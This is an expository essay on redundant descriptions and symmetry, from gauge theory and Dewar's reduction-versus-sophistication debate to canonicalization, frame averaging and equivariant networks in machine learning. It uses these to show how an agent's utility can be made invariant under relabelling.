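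Physicists use covariant values in other theories too. The lectures *Quantum Groups from Path Integrals* discuss a theory in which the exponential of the action is an ordinary complex number for a closed surface, such as a sphere. For a surface with an edge, the exponential is an element of a "complex line", a one-dimensional space that depends on the field at the edge. It becomes a number only when someone chooses a unit in that space. If we cut a closed surface along a circle, the values of the pieces still combine to give the number for the whole.

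Self-maps limit what a covariant value can be. Baez and Dolan discuss "structure types", which assign to each finite set all the structures of some kind on it, such as all rankings of its members. Relabelling the members carries each ranking to another. Swapping two interchangeable people turns each of their two possible rankings into the other, so an agent cannot choose one without adding something that tells the people apart.

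### Surplus structure as what a functor forgets

Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding Gauge*, uses functors to test for surplus structure. The test depends on three properties that a functor can have:

- It is full if every map between the images of two objects comes from a map between the objects themselves.
- It is faithful if different maps between the same two objects stay different.
- It is essentially surjective if every object in the target is isomorphic to the image of some object.

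A functor that is not full forgets "structure", one that is not faithful forgets "stuff", and one that is not essentially surjective forgets "properties". On Weatherall's account, a theory has surplus structure if a functor to another theory forgets structure but preserves everything observable. The table applies this classification to the corridor. The functors from the orbits are gauge fixings because they map each orbit to one of its states.

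| From | To | Missing property | What the functor forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states, identities only | Three orbits | full | structure |
| Four states with reflections | Three orbits | faithful | stuff |
| Three orbits | Four states with reflections | full | structure |
| Three orbits | Four states, identities only | essentially surjective | properties |

In the first row, (0, 1) and (1, 0) share an orbit, but no map connects them, so the identity on that orbit does not come from any map between them. The surplus structure is the distinction between left and right. Weatherall's main example has the same form. If gauge transformations do not count as maps, no map connects the zero potential to the potential ∇ψ, although their fields are identical.

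Nguyen and colleagues consider the second row closer to what physicists mean by surplus. Physicists who use potentials already treat gauge-related ones as equivalent, and the additional maps are what their theory has beyond the orbits. On this view, the surplus is the stuff that the quotient forgets.

Bradley and Weatherall reply that additional maps are a sign of less structure, as in their compass example. The third row compares the same two models as the second, but in the opposite direction, and by Weatherall's test the quotient now has surplus structure. For example, the state (1, 1) could lose its reflection only if something distinguished the two ends of the corridor, which would be added structure. Similarly, they argue that removing the constant phases from electromagnetism amounts to fixing a zero on every dial. This is possible on a simple patch, but no smooth choice of zeros exists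 on a sphere around a monopole. They therefore agree with Nguyen and colleagues that physicists should keep the maps, but their reason is that the quotient has too much structure to extend to every case. They also correct Weatherall's earlier paper, which claimed that a functor much like the one in the second row forgot nothing.

The disagreement does not affect which numerical utilities are acceptable, since these are functions of the three orbits on either view. Deciding which self-maps are genuine matters more. *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* objects to adding constant gauge transformations to a theory of potentials by stipulation, because they leave every potential unchanged. The reflection of (1, 1), by contrast, exchanges two cells. If a designer stipulated two extra self-maps for (1, 1) that moved nothing, its weight would fall from ½ to ¼. The expected utility of having exactly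 one cell occupied would then rise from ½ to 4/7, although the corridor had not changed.

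## Reduction against sophistication, 2016 to 2026

The disagreement over whether the quotient removes surplus structure or only useful maps is part of a wider debate about how to revise a theory with redundant descriptions. In 2016, Dewar contrasted reduction, which leaves only invariant quantities, with sophistication, which keeps the redundant descriptions and treats them as isomorphic. The two strategies usually allow the same utilities, but they can differ in practice when a designer adds to a model, joins two models or compares outcomes.

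### Three versions of the glove theory

Dewar posted the proposal as a preprint in April 2016 and published it in 2019. Its glove theory has two predicates, L for left-handed and R for right-handed, and its axioms state that every object is L or R and none is both. Swapping L and R preserves the axioms but turns a world of two left gloves and one right glove into a world of one left glove and two right ones. Dewar assumes that such descriptions represent the same situation and asks how to revise the theory accordingly.

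The reduced theory replaces L and R with a single relation, "x matches y", which holds between gloves of the same handedness. It needs four axioms:

- Every glove matches itself.
- If x matches y, then y matches x.
- If x matches y and y matches z, then x matches z.
- If x does not match y and y does not match z, then x matches z.

The last axiom rules out a third class of gloves.

External sophistication keeps the original models, with their labels L and R, and adds the stipulation that swapping the labels is an isomorphism. A sentence is then true if it holds under both labellings, false if it fails under both, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

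Internal sophistication rebuilds the models so that the swap is an isomorphism without our having to declare it one. Each new model contains a set of gloves, two unnamed "chiralities", and a function that assigns to each chirality the gloves that have it. An isomorphism between two models matches their gloves and their chiralities, and it can match the chiralities in either order. To evaluate a sentence that contains L, we have to choose which chirality L stands for. Dewar proves that this choice makes no difference to sentences that are invariant under the swap.

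Mathematicians use both methods. They can define a vector space internally, by stating rules for adding and scaling vectors, or externally, as a space of lists of numbers in which invertible linear transformations count as isomorphisms.

### Left gloves and matching pairs

These papers do not discuss utilities, but the glove theory is a convenient test case. Suppose there are three gloves. One agent's utility, U, is the number of left gloves. Another's, V, is the number of pairs of gloves with the same handedness.

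| Left gloves | Right gloves | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The swap exchanges the first row with the last and the second with the third. V stays the same each time, but U does not.

All three versions of the theory allow V and rule out U. In the reduced theory, the designer cannot even write U, because the theory has no predicate for left gloves. Under both forms of sophistication, the designer has to check for the mistake. Under external sophistication, the designer can write U, but it gives isomorphic models different values, such as 3 and 0. Under internal sophistication, U has no value until someone decides which chirality to call left, and nothing in the model favours either choice.

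The agreement holds generally for this theory, because Dewar proves that the reduced and sophisticated versions have equivalent categories of models. Equivalent categories have matching isomorphism classes, so every utility that respects isomorphism in one version corresponds to exactly one in the other. An agent could also value wearable pairs, each a left glove and a right one. Three gloves make one such pair if one differs in handedness from the other two, and none if all three have the same handedness.

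U fails only if the swap is redundant. Bradley and Weatherall point out in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* that the symmetry alone does not show that it is. Someone might think, as Kant did, that a single glove in an otherwise empty world would still be either left or right. That person would have a reason to keep L and R, and could consistently want the glove to be a left one.

### Consequences that become assumptions

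Dewar prefers sophistication partly because a reduced theory may have to assume what the original explains, as in the example of three particles on a line. In the original glove theory, the definition of "matches" implies that if x matches y, then y matches x. The reduced theory has to assume this as an axiom. Similarly, in electrostatics, an electric field derived from a potential automatically has no curl, but a theory that contains only the field has to add this as a separate law.

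Bradley (2023), in *The Representational Role of Sophisticated Theories*, responds to this argument by questioning whether a theory is better because a fact follows from its axioms instead of being one of them. Bradley also argues that the reduced theory has an explanatory advantage, since it automatically gives mirror-image descriptions the same model, whereas a sophisticated theory may have to stipulate that they are equivalent. Dewar grants that reduction may bring compensating gains and claims only that it loses something. On Dewar's view, the two versions agree about what exists, and whether they count as the same theory depends on how much weight one gives to explanation.

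Dewar's other argument is practical. To reduce a theory, we need a complete set of invariants, meaning that any two models that agree on all of them differ only by a symmetry. We then need laws that allow neither too many models nor too few. Both can be hard to find, while external sophistication requires only a list of the symmetries.

### Declaring models the same

External sophistication is easy because it lets us declare certain models equivalent without saying what they have in common. As Jacobs recounts, the philosophers Niels Martens and James Read objected in 2020 that this is not an honest realism about the theory. A realist should say which parts of a theory describe the world. If two models appear to describe different worlds, we also need more than a declaration to explain why they really describe the same one.

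Jacobs replies that external sophistication does have definite commitments, namely to everything that the theory's structure can define. The argument uses a theorem by Thomas Barrett. If we add a new relation to a theory's models and every isomorphism of the old structure preserves it, then any two models with the same old structure also have the same new relation, so the old structure already determined it. In the externally sophisticated glove theory, "matches" passes this test but "is left-handed" does not. Internal and external sophistication use the same isomorphisms, so they have the same commitments. Jacobs notes that the theorem covers ordinary predicates and relations, and that extending it to the geometrical language of modern physics would take further work.

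Even so, Jacobs rejects external sophistication, partly because it represents physical structure only indirectly, like Wallace's family of coordinate systems. In Jacobs's view, it also reverses the order of explanation by inferring physical structure from the equivalence of models, when models are equivalent because they represent the same structure. Jacobs compares this to identifying Newton as "the man whom we call 'Newton'", which picks out the right person but doesn't describe him. Jacobs also likens the method to a freedom of information request, where you have to know the right question to get the answer.

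The same limitation applies to utilities. External sophistication lets a designer test a proposed utility by checking whether the declared isomorphisms change its value, but it does not help the designer think of one. An internally sophisticated model contains two unnamed classes of gloves, so a designer can readily think of utilities such as the size of the larger class. A designer who knew only that L and R were interchangeable would have to think of that utility first and then test it.

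### A reference glove

Bradley's own argument for sophistication concerns what its models can represent. Bradley distinguishes a theory's theoretical structure, which isomorphic models share, from its auxiliary structure, the further distinctions that the mathematics lets us draw between those models. In the sophisticated glove theory, the labels L and R are auxiliary.

A theory of gloves may have one model in which every glove is left and another in which every glove is right. These models are isomorphic, and either can represent a world of matching gloves. But if we add a glove that is left in both models, it matches all the others in the first model and none in the second, so the two models now represent different situations. The reduced theory has only one model of the original gloves, so to distinguish the two situations we would have to add a statement about how the gloves in one relate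 to the gloves in the other.

A designer can replace the utility for left gloves with an invariant one by adding a reference object to the model. Suppose the designer chose "the number of left gloves" because the gloves' owner has only a left hand. Once the model includes the hand, the utility can become "the number of gloves that fit the owner". In the sophisticated theory, the designer can keep the old description of the gloves, label the hand L and count the gloves with the same label. In the reduced theory, the description "three matching gloves" doesn't specify whether the hand fits all of them or none.

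Bradley's other example involves joining two collections. Suppose each of two boxes contains two gloves that match, meaning they fit the same hand. If all four gloves match, the combined collection has six matching pairs and no wearable ones. If the boxes contain gloves for opposite hands, it has two matching pairs and can also make two wearable pairs. The reduced descriptions of the boxes are the same in both cases. With labels, we can describe the boxes as LL and LL in the first case and as LL and RR in the second.

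This resembles the gap between Rovelli's two fleets of spaceships, except that the missing fact has only two possible values. Comparing one glove from each box would supply it. If two people labelled the boxes independently, the labels cannot replace that comparison, because one person's L could be the other's R. Sophistication therefore lets the designer record the missing fact conveniently but does not reveal it.

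If the model includes the hand and both boxes from the start, the reduced theory can state every relevant relation too. Bradley likewise expects auxiliary structure to matter more for theories of subsystems than for theories of the whole universe. Bradley also warns against treating the labels as theoretical structure, because the models could then no longer represent the same situation and the excess structure would return.

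### Whether the two strategies differ in physics

In logic, reduction changes a theory's axioms, while sophistication keeps the axioms and changes the models that interpret them. In *We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (accepted version 2026), Bradley and Weatherall argue that reduction and internal sophistication do not differ in this way for field theories such as electromagnetism and general relativity. Physicists usually present these theories as a class of models and the maps between them, not as axioms in formal logic. Both strategies then build new models with less structure, so that descriptions related by a symmetry become equivalent. Bradley and Weatherall still regard external sophistication as a separate, well-defined procedure.

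Even a reduced theory can have several models for the same situation if names are redundant. In the gloves example, suppose there are three gloves named a, b and c. The original theory has eight models, one for each way of assigning L or R to the gloves. The reduced theory has four. All the gloves match in one model, and a different glove is the odd one out in each of the other three. Those three are isomorphic, because renaming the gloves turns any one into any other. A utility that equals 1 when glove a is the odd one out and 0 otherwise has a definite value in every reduced model, but it is not invariant under renaming. The designer therefore still has to treat isomorphic models as the same after reduction if the names are redundant.

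Bradley and Weatherall make a similar point about physics. Any sufficiently rich theory has isomorphic copies of its models, and physicists have to ignore the differences between the copies, whether or not anyone calls the theory reduced. Some formulations of electromagnetism have several isomorphic models where another has only one. They accept that this can be useful, as Bradley's auxiliary structure is, but they think its value depends on the task.

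In *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, March and Read (2025) try to make the distinction precise. They propose that reduction and sophistication are relations among an original theory, a new theory, a map between them and a set of symmetries of the original, rather than properties of a single theory. This fits the glove example, where the theory of matching is a reduction of the original with respect to swapping hands but does not reduce the redundancy in the gloves' names. Bradley and Weatherall discuss the proposal and maintain that recent attempts of this kind either share the problems of Dewar's distinction or address a different question.

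March and Read's approach helps a designer because it makes the map between old and new models explicit. The designer can then work out which utilities carry over, which the labels "reduced" and "sophisticated" don't show. Suppose the map takes each old model to a new one. Any utility on the new models then gives a utility on the old ones, by assigning each old model the value of the new model it maps to. An old utility gives a utility on the new models only if it is constant on each set of models that the map merges, as with the quotient.

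### When physicists can ignore a symmetry

Physicists often leave a theory's symmetries implicit because the mathematics already handles them. Under a criterion Gomes proposed in 2026, a symmetry can remain implicit if it is an automorphism of the theory's background. Each model is divided into the background, B, which is the same in every model, and the content, φ, which varies. An automorphism of B is a transformation that preserves all of B's structure.

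Gomes illustrates this with a globe. The background is a perfectly round sphere, and the content is the arrangement of land and sea. Every rotation is an automorphism of the sphere. Turning the globe moves the land to different points of the sphere but does not produce a new geography, and nobody worries about which orientation is the true one.

The criterion would be trivial if we could choose any background B that satisfied it. Gomes therefore requires B to be what physicists hold fixed, and need to hold fixed, in the kind of work they are doing.

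Gomes tested the criterion on a small set of widely used textbooks and lecture notes on general relativity and gauge theory, checking whether a symmetry appears in the index and chapter headings and whether the main derivations depend on it. Gomes also looked for special tools, such as gauge fixing, and for uses of the symmetry to diagnose errors.

In general relativity, the books mostly ignore changes of coordinates when they treat spacetime as a whole. They discuss them explicitly when they approximate gravity as a small disturbance, predict the future from initial data, or divide spacetime into slices. Each time, they introduce additional background that most coordinate changes do not preserve. Gauge transformations are prominent in books that use potentials but mostly absent from books that use bundles. The pattern fits the criterion well, although Gomes chose and judged the books knowing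 what the criterion predicted.

The first of these settings shows how an additional background can mislead an agent. For weak gravity, physicists write the metric, which determines distances, as a fixed flat metric plus a small correction h. In one dimension, a straight line with a coordinate x that measures distance directly has h = 0. If we use y = x/1.01 instead, the squared distance between two points is 1.0201 times the squared difference in y, so h = 0.0201. An agent with the utility −h², meant to reward flatness, would give the second description a lower value even though the line has not changed. A utility based on the distance between two marks would give both descriptions the same value. For example, marks at x = 0 and x = 101 are at y = 0 and y = 100, and both descriptions put them 101 units apart.

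The criterion suggests a way to write safe utilities. If a designer defines a utility using only the background and the content, no automorphism of the background can change its value. On the round globe, total land area is such a utility, but land area north of the equator is not, because a round sphere has no equator. If the designer adds an axis because the planet spins, latitude is a legitimate thing to value, since tilting the land relative to the axis changes the climate. If the axis only makes calculations easier, all rotations are still redundant, and the designer has to check every utility that mentions latitude.

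### Superposing states and joining regions

Gomes finds that even when a theory meets the criterion, symmetry becomes relevant again in some tasks, such as superposing quantum states and joining descriptions of neighbouring regions. Both tasks require comparing descriptions, and a transformation that is harmless when we consider a description alone may not be harmless when we apply it to only one of the two we are comparing.

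Suppose shifts along a line are redundant, and two quantum states each describe a particle by the same narrow, bell-shaped wave. If the peaks coincide, the sum of the waves has one peak. If we first shift one wave by 10 units, the sum has two peaks 10 units apart. The shift makes no difference to either state alone, but it produces a physically different superposition, so a physicist has to decide how to line up the states before adding them. In a quantum theory of gravity, the states may describe spaces with different shapes, and then there is no obvious way to match up their points.

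The globe shows why joining regions can be difficult. Suppose one mapmaker has described the northern hemisphere and another the southern, and each description is correct up to a rotation about the poles. To assemble the globe, they also need the angle between the halves, which they may be able to find by matching coastlines at the equator. If the equator is all ocean, the descriptions do not determine the distance between a northern city and a southern one, so an agent that wanted those cities to be close could not calculate its utility from the descriptions.

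### Comparing outcomes

Expected utility usually avoids the problem that arises with superpositions, because the agent evaluates each outcome before combining them. If three matching gloves and two matching gloves plus an odd one are equally likely, the expected number of matching pairs is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The agent can label the hands differently in each outcome without affecting the result.

An agent that combined the descriptions first could miscount the matching pairs. Suppose it knows that three gloves match and gives equal weight to the descriptions LLL and RRR. Averaging them glove by glove gives each glove an even chance of being left-handed. If the agent then treated the gloves as independent, each of the three pairs would have an even chance of matching, so it would expect 1.5 matching pairs instead of 3.

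A utility may also compare outcomes directly. Suppose an agent is displaying three numbered gloves and wants the arrangement to differ from a catalogue in as few gloves as possible. In the catalogue, gloves 1 and 2 match and glove 3 is the odd one out. The agent can choose arrangement X, in which glove 1 is the odd one out, or arrangement Y, in which glove 2 is.

To count the differences, the agent has to decide which class of gloves in the display corresponds to which class in the catalogue. Dewar holds that there is no fact about which handedness in one world is the same as a given handedness in another. But there are only two possible matchings, because matching one class determines the match for the other. The agent could choose between them by assuming that a particular glove has the same handedness in both the display and the catalogue, or by taking whichever matching gives the fewest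 differences.

| Matching rule | Gloves that differ in X | Gloves that differ in Y | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glove 1 is the same | 1 | 2 | X |
| Glove 2 is the same | 2 | 1 | Y |
| Fewest differences | 1 | 1 | neither |

The agent's preference depends on the rule, just as the preference of an agent with U = x1 depended on the gauge. Gomes's conventions for representing each situation could supply such a rule, but their convenience would again be no reason to prefer X to Y. If the gloves have been in one place since someone wrote the catalogue, their history may determine which rule to use. For example, turning a glove inside out reverses its handedness, so a record of which gloves people had turned would show how the classes correspond. There is no such evidence for two outcomes with no shared history.

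The designer can also choose a comparison that does not need the classes to correspond. The agent could count the pairs of gloves that match in the display but not in the catalogue, or vice versa. There are two such pairs for X and two for Y, so the agent is indifferent. But it still has to know which glove in the display is glove 1 in the catalogue.

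## Invariant features, canonicalization and averaging in machine learning, 2017 to 2026

A designer who writes a utility by hand can check whether relabeling the gloves changes it. A neural network that learns the utility from examples has no short formula to check, so the designer has to build or train the network to be invariant. Machine-learning researchers have developed several methods for this, often to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. That task resembles learning a utility, because energy is a single number that depends on the state, and rotating the atoms, shifting them or listing them in a different order doesn't change it. But physicists know in advance that energy is invariant, whereas people's ratings of a situation may vary with its description.

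### Methods and their costs

One method is to give the network only invariant features, which amounts to using the quotient. For n points, these could be the n(n − 1)/2 distances between them. DeepSets, a design that Manzil Zaheer and colleagues published in 2017, applies the same function to every point and adds the results, so relabelling the points does not change the output. Equivariant networks also carry quantities that rotate with the input, such as vectors, and combine them into an invariant number at the end.

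Invariant features take little computation, but they can leave out too much. A set of invariants is complete if any two descriptions with the same values for all of them lie in the same orbit. An unordered list of distances is not complete. For example, fence posts at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 1) form a trapezoid, and posts at (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −3) form a kite. The six distances are √2, √2, 2, √10, √10 and 4 in both cases. The trapezoid encloses an area of 3 and the kite an area of 4, but a utility learned from the list must give both fields the same value. Recording which posts each distance connects would distinguish the two fields, but a shape and its mirror image would still have the same distances, so a network using only distances could not distinguish a left glove from a right one.

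Canonicalization is gauge fixing. An algorithm moves each input to a standard pose, and an ordinary network then processes it once. The rule for choosing the pose can be fixed, such as centring the points at zero, or learned by a second network. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) explains that canonicalization works with any task network if the chosen transformation changes along with the input. Other methods search for the best pose by optimization, so they don't need a specially designed network.

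Some inputs have no canonical form. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) discusses lists of numbers whose overall sign is redundant and must be chosen by a rule that does not depend on the order of the entries. No such rule can choose between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because swapping the entries turns each list into the other.

Full averaging runs the network on every transformed version of the input, so its cost grows with the size of the group, and 30 atoms already have 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³², possible orders. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, showed that averaging over a small set of transformations can be enough if the set depends on the input in the right way. They call this set a frame, F(X), and replace a function φ by

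(1/|F(X)|) · Σ φ(g⁻¹·X), with the sum running over every g in F(X).

The frame must satisfy F(h·X) = hF(X), which means that transforming the input by h multiplies every member of its frame by h. The average is then invariant. Replacing X with h·X changes each g to hg, and (hg)⁻¹·(h·X) = g⁻¹·X, so the terms of the sum stay the same.

For a cloud of points, Puny and colleagues move the centre to the origin and find the principal axes. The first axis is the direction in which the points spread out most, and the others are at right angles to it. Each axis can point either way, so the frame has 4 poses in the plane and 8 in three dimensions. The network therefore runs only 4 or 8 times per input, although the group of rotations is infinite.

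Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples without changing the network. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many versions of each example a network would need to learn a symmetry of atoms this way. It would need 2 for inversion through a point, about 20,000 for rotations, 30! for reordering 30 neighbouring atoms, and infinitely many for shifts. Most current networks for atoms therefore build in symmetry under reordering and shifts, and researchers mainly disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry.

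A random sample of the group can give most of the benefit of using the whole group. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, study a class of estimators that choose from an r-dimensional space of functions, in which the invariant functions form a subspace of dimension r_inv. They prove that a sample of roughly r/r_inv transformations gives the same rate of learning as the whole group. If r is 1,000 and r_inv is 100, that is on the order of ten transformations, even if the group is infinite. They also prove that if the space of functions is rich enough, only the whole group makes the result exactly invariant.

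### A near tie between two axes

Using principal axes to choose a standard pose causes problems when two of the axes are almost equally long. For example, suppose four labelled points lie in the plane, with points 1 and 2 at (a, 0) and (−a, 0) and points 3 and 4 at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotations and reflections are redundant, and a network has learned the utility U = x1², where x1 is the horizontal coordinate of point 1. This utility is not invariant, so the designer applies it to a standard pose in which the longer axis is horizontal.

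If a = 1.01, the longer axis runs through points 1 and 2 and is already horizontal, and U is 1.02. If a = 0.99, the longer axis runs through points 3 and 4, so the algorithm turns the cloud by 90°. This puts point 1 on the vertical axis, and U falls to 0 even though two of the points moved by only 0.02.

| a | Longer axis horizontal | Longer axis vertical | Average over all rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
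| 1.01 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The two canonicalization rules also rank the clouds in opposite orders. Averaging over the four poses in the frame gives the same values as the first rule, because the poses differ only in coordinate signs and U squares the coordinate. Averaging over all rotations gives a²/2, which changes smoothly. At a = 1 the axes tie, so Puny and colleagues' frame is undefined.

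### When no continuous rule exists

Replacing the longer-axis rule with a better one would not solve the problem for every cloud. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel proved in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) that for several common groups no canonicalization is continuous. Singer had proved a similar result for gauge fields. The table gives their results for n points in d dimensions, with rotations and reflections about a fixed centre.

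| Redundant transformations | Is a continuous canonicalization possible? |
|---|---|
| Shifts | yes |
| Reorderings | yes if d = 1; no if d and n are both at least 2 |
| Rotations | yes if n < d; no if n ≥ d ≥ 2 |
| Rotations and reflections | yes if n ≤ d; no if n > d |

Two labelled points in the plane have no continuous canonicalization under rotation. If the scale is fixed so that the squares of the points' distances from the centre add up to 1, the possible pairs form a three-dimensional sphere, in which any loop can shrink to a point. As in Singer's proof, a continuous canonicalization would make this space a product, here of the space of orbits and a circle of rotations, but then a loop around the circle could not shrink to a point.

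Ordinary frames have the same problem with reorderings. Dym and colleagues prove that for n points in two or more dimensions, only the frame containing all n! reorderings preserves the continuity of every function. A set of reorderings cannot change gradually, so a frame that preserves continuity must stay the same while the points move without colliding. In the plane, two points can move around each other until they have swapped places. The definition of a frame requires its members to change by the same swap, and only the full set of reorderings is unchanged by every swap. On a line, points cannot swap places without colliding, which is why sorting works for single numbers. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite frame preserves continuity.

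Dym and colleagues solve this with a weighted frame, in which each pose has a weight that changes continuously with the input and reaches zero before the pose becomes ill-defined. For rotations in the plane, they use one pose for each point, turning the cloud until that point lies on the positive horizontal axis. Points close to the centre get no weight, because a tiny movement could reverse their direction. In the four-point example, if the weight rises steadily from 0 at half the greatest distance from the centre to 1 at the greatest distance, the utility is 0.52 for a = 1.01 and 0.49 for a = 0.99, so the jump disappears. For reorderings of 100 distinct points in the plane, a weighted frame needs at most 198 of the 100! possible reorderings.

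They tested the methods on handwritten digits, each converted to 100 points in random order. A simple network classified 25.5% of the digits correctly on its own and 85.6% when an algorithm sorted the points from left to right. With weighted frames it reached 88.4% and 88.7%, but only by averaging over 25 randomly drawn orders for each test input. With a single order, accuracy fell to about 75%. Drawing the 25 orders at random from all 100! possible orders gave 22.6%, because 25 is a negligible fraction of them.

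### Canonicalization against averaging

Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, explain why jumps also make learning harder. A network whose output varies smoothly can predict well for a new input if it was trained on a similar one, so it needs enough examples to have one near every possible input. If the network is invariant, the examples need only cover the quotient. With canonicalization they must cover the set of standard poses, which takes at least as many examples, and without either they must cover every description.

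Suppose the sign of a number is redundant. The rule "use the positive number" keeps similar situations together, and Sverdlov and colleagues prove that it is as good as working on the quotient. They contrast it with a poor rule, which uses the positive number if it is above ½ and the negative one otherwise. This sends 0.51 to 0.51 but 0.49 to −0.49, so training on one helps little with the other. When the redundancy is the order of a set of points in two or more dimensions, a common rule sorts them by the first coordinate and uses the others to break ties. The number of examples needed to cover its standard poses grows exponentially with the number of points. The growth is only polynomial if the rule instead orders the points along a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through space and keeps its neighbouring parts close together.

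Their experiments support the predicted order. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each approach classified correctly. Where they tried two canonicalizations, it shows the better one.

| Task | Symmetry ignored | Canonicalization | Averaging or built-in invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects, with points in any order | 44.1 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| 3D objects, with unknown signs for the principal axes | 72.9 | 74.2 | 76.0 |
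| Digits, with quarter turns | 94.7 | 96.5 | 97.3 |
| Digits stored as the weights of a network | 16.3 | 31.1 | 86.7 |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparisons because they average the output of an ordinary network. The first and last rows use specialised networks in the final column, whose design may explain part of the gain. In the first task, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 56 percentage points to 8 with Hilbert ordering and 4 with DeepSets, so most of the gain came from better generalization. In the second task, augmentation did as well as canonicalization but took longer to train.

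The theory compares upper limits on the error, which may be far from the actual errors. Sverdlov and colleagues also cite an earlier result that canonicalized models can sometimes approximate the target function better than averaged ones, and can therefore outperform them given enough data. The number of examples needed can differ by at most a factor equal to the size of the group, so the difference is limited for a small group.

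### Whether built-in symmetry still helps at large scale

Equivariant networks are more complicated than ordinary ones and often run more slowly. With enough data, an ordinary network might learn the symmetry. According to *Zatom-1* (2026), many researchers who model molecules came to prefer ordinary networks after the success of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and has no built-in rotational symmetry. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) mentions less computation and easier scaling to very large datasets as possible advantages of ordinary networks.

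Bigi and colleagues give strong evidence that ordinary networks can compete with equivariant ones. They trained a network with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry on three large datasets of materials. On a standard test of material stability, it scored 0.924 against 0.925 for eSEN, a leading equivariant network, and it predicted the vibrations of crystals more accurately. On a dataset of molecules, a smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. It needed more passes through the training data, but each pass took less computation. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, gave a standard transformer with a billion parameters only the coordinates and types of atoms, along with overall properties such as charge. It was competitive in accuracy with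 an equivariant network trained with the same amount of computation.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the error falls as a power of computation. The exponent was 0.14 for an ordinary network, 0.17 and 0.26 for two networks with simpler forms of built-in symmetry, and 0.40 for eSEN. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 28% for the ordinary network and 60% for eSEN, so the gap widens as computation increases.

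Augmentation did not close this gap. In training that reused 1% of the data 100 times, augmentation kept the ordinary network from memorising the examples but did not make its error fall any faster with computation. Adding a penalty for asymmetric predictions took six times as much computation and left the exponent unchanged. The study did not test canonicalization or frames.

The four networks differ in more than symmetry, which weakens the comparison. But eSEN's exponent also improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh raised only the order of the geometric quantities it carries. Their ordinary network was a basic design, while Bigi and colleagues used a highly developed one, so engineering may explain part of the disagreement. *Zatom-1* also reports that an equivariant version of its network trained faster and scored higher on molecules.

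Earlier results were mixed too. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in classifying images, and a 2022 study that found a large advantage in dividing spherical images into regions. For *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained networks to predict how solid objects move and collide. The equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every level of computation. When they trained on the same small dataset thousands of times, augmentation made the ordinary network as accurate as the equivariant one. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that networks with exact symmetry improve faster as data increases, but that augmentation sometimes does better when data is scarce.

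### Small asymmetries under optimization

A network can be accurate without being exactly invariant. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared a network that has symmetry built in with ordinary networks of various sizes, trained on varying amounts of data. The best ordinary network had about a million times the symmetry error of the built-in one, and using 313 times as many parameters and 16 times as much data did not remove that error. Training on transformations from the whole group (augmentation) could make an ordinary network equally accurate at the task, but still not exactly symmetric. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) likewise found that augmentation could not guarantee consistent results when objects in an image change size independently.

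Small asymmetries can matter when something optimizes the network's output, as an agent with a learned utility would. Bigi and colleagues used their network to search for low-energy arrangements of titanium, starting from an unstable symmetric crystal. An equivariant network predicts forces that balance exactly on this crystal, so the search never leaves it. The ordinary network's slight directional error pushed the crystal into a very different structure. Averaging over a grid of rotations delayed the change but did not prevent it.

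Bigi and colleagues consider such errors mostly harmless and sometimes useful, since they can help a search escape from an unstable structure. But they could make an agent waste effort. If a network rates a chair 0.01 higher when it faces north, an agent with nothing better to do would keep turning chairs north, even if its designer thought direction was irrelevant. Averaging over the four quarter turns would make north, south, east and west equally good, but the ratings could still favor those directions over the ones in between.

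Building in too much symmetry would cause a different problem if direction did matter, for example because the chair should face a window. The designer could include the window in the input and rotate it with the chair, or use symmetry only inside the network. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) reports that the second approach improved classification of ordinary photographs, which are usually upright, without requiring the final answer to be invariant.

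### Ratings that depend on the description

In these experiments, the correct answer does not depend on the description. A rotated chair is still a chair, and all the methods are meant to compute the same invariant function. The choice of method affects only computation and accuracy if people's ratings of a situation also do not depend on its description. But if the ratings vary with the description, different methods produce different utilities, and no test of accuracy can show which is correct.

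Suppose that z and −z describe the same situation, and that people rate z at 1 and −z at −1. Augmentation copies each rating to the other description, so each description has both ratings in the training data. A network that minimises the squared error learns their mean, 0. Averaging the trained network over z and −z instead would have the same effect, and Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that the two procedures are equivalent for their class of estimators. Averaging turns any odd utility, meaning one with U(−z) = −U(z), into zero, which is the closest invariant function to it.

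Canonicalization keeps a value, but the choice of rule determines which one. If U = z and z can be any number, the rule "use the positive number" gives |z| and the opposite rule gives −|z|. The agent wants z to be as far from zero as possible under the first rule and as close to zero as possible under the second. Sverdlov and colleagues choose the direction of each principal axis so that the average cube of the coordinates along it is positive. This convention is sensible for recognising objects such as chairs, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer one side of an object to the other.

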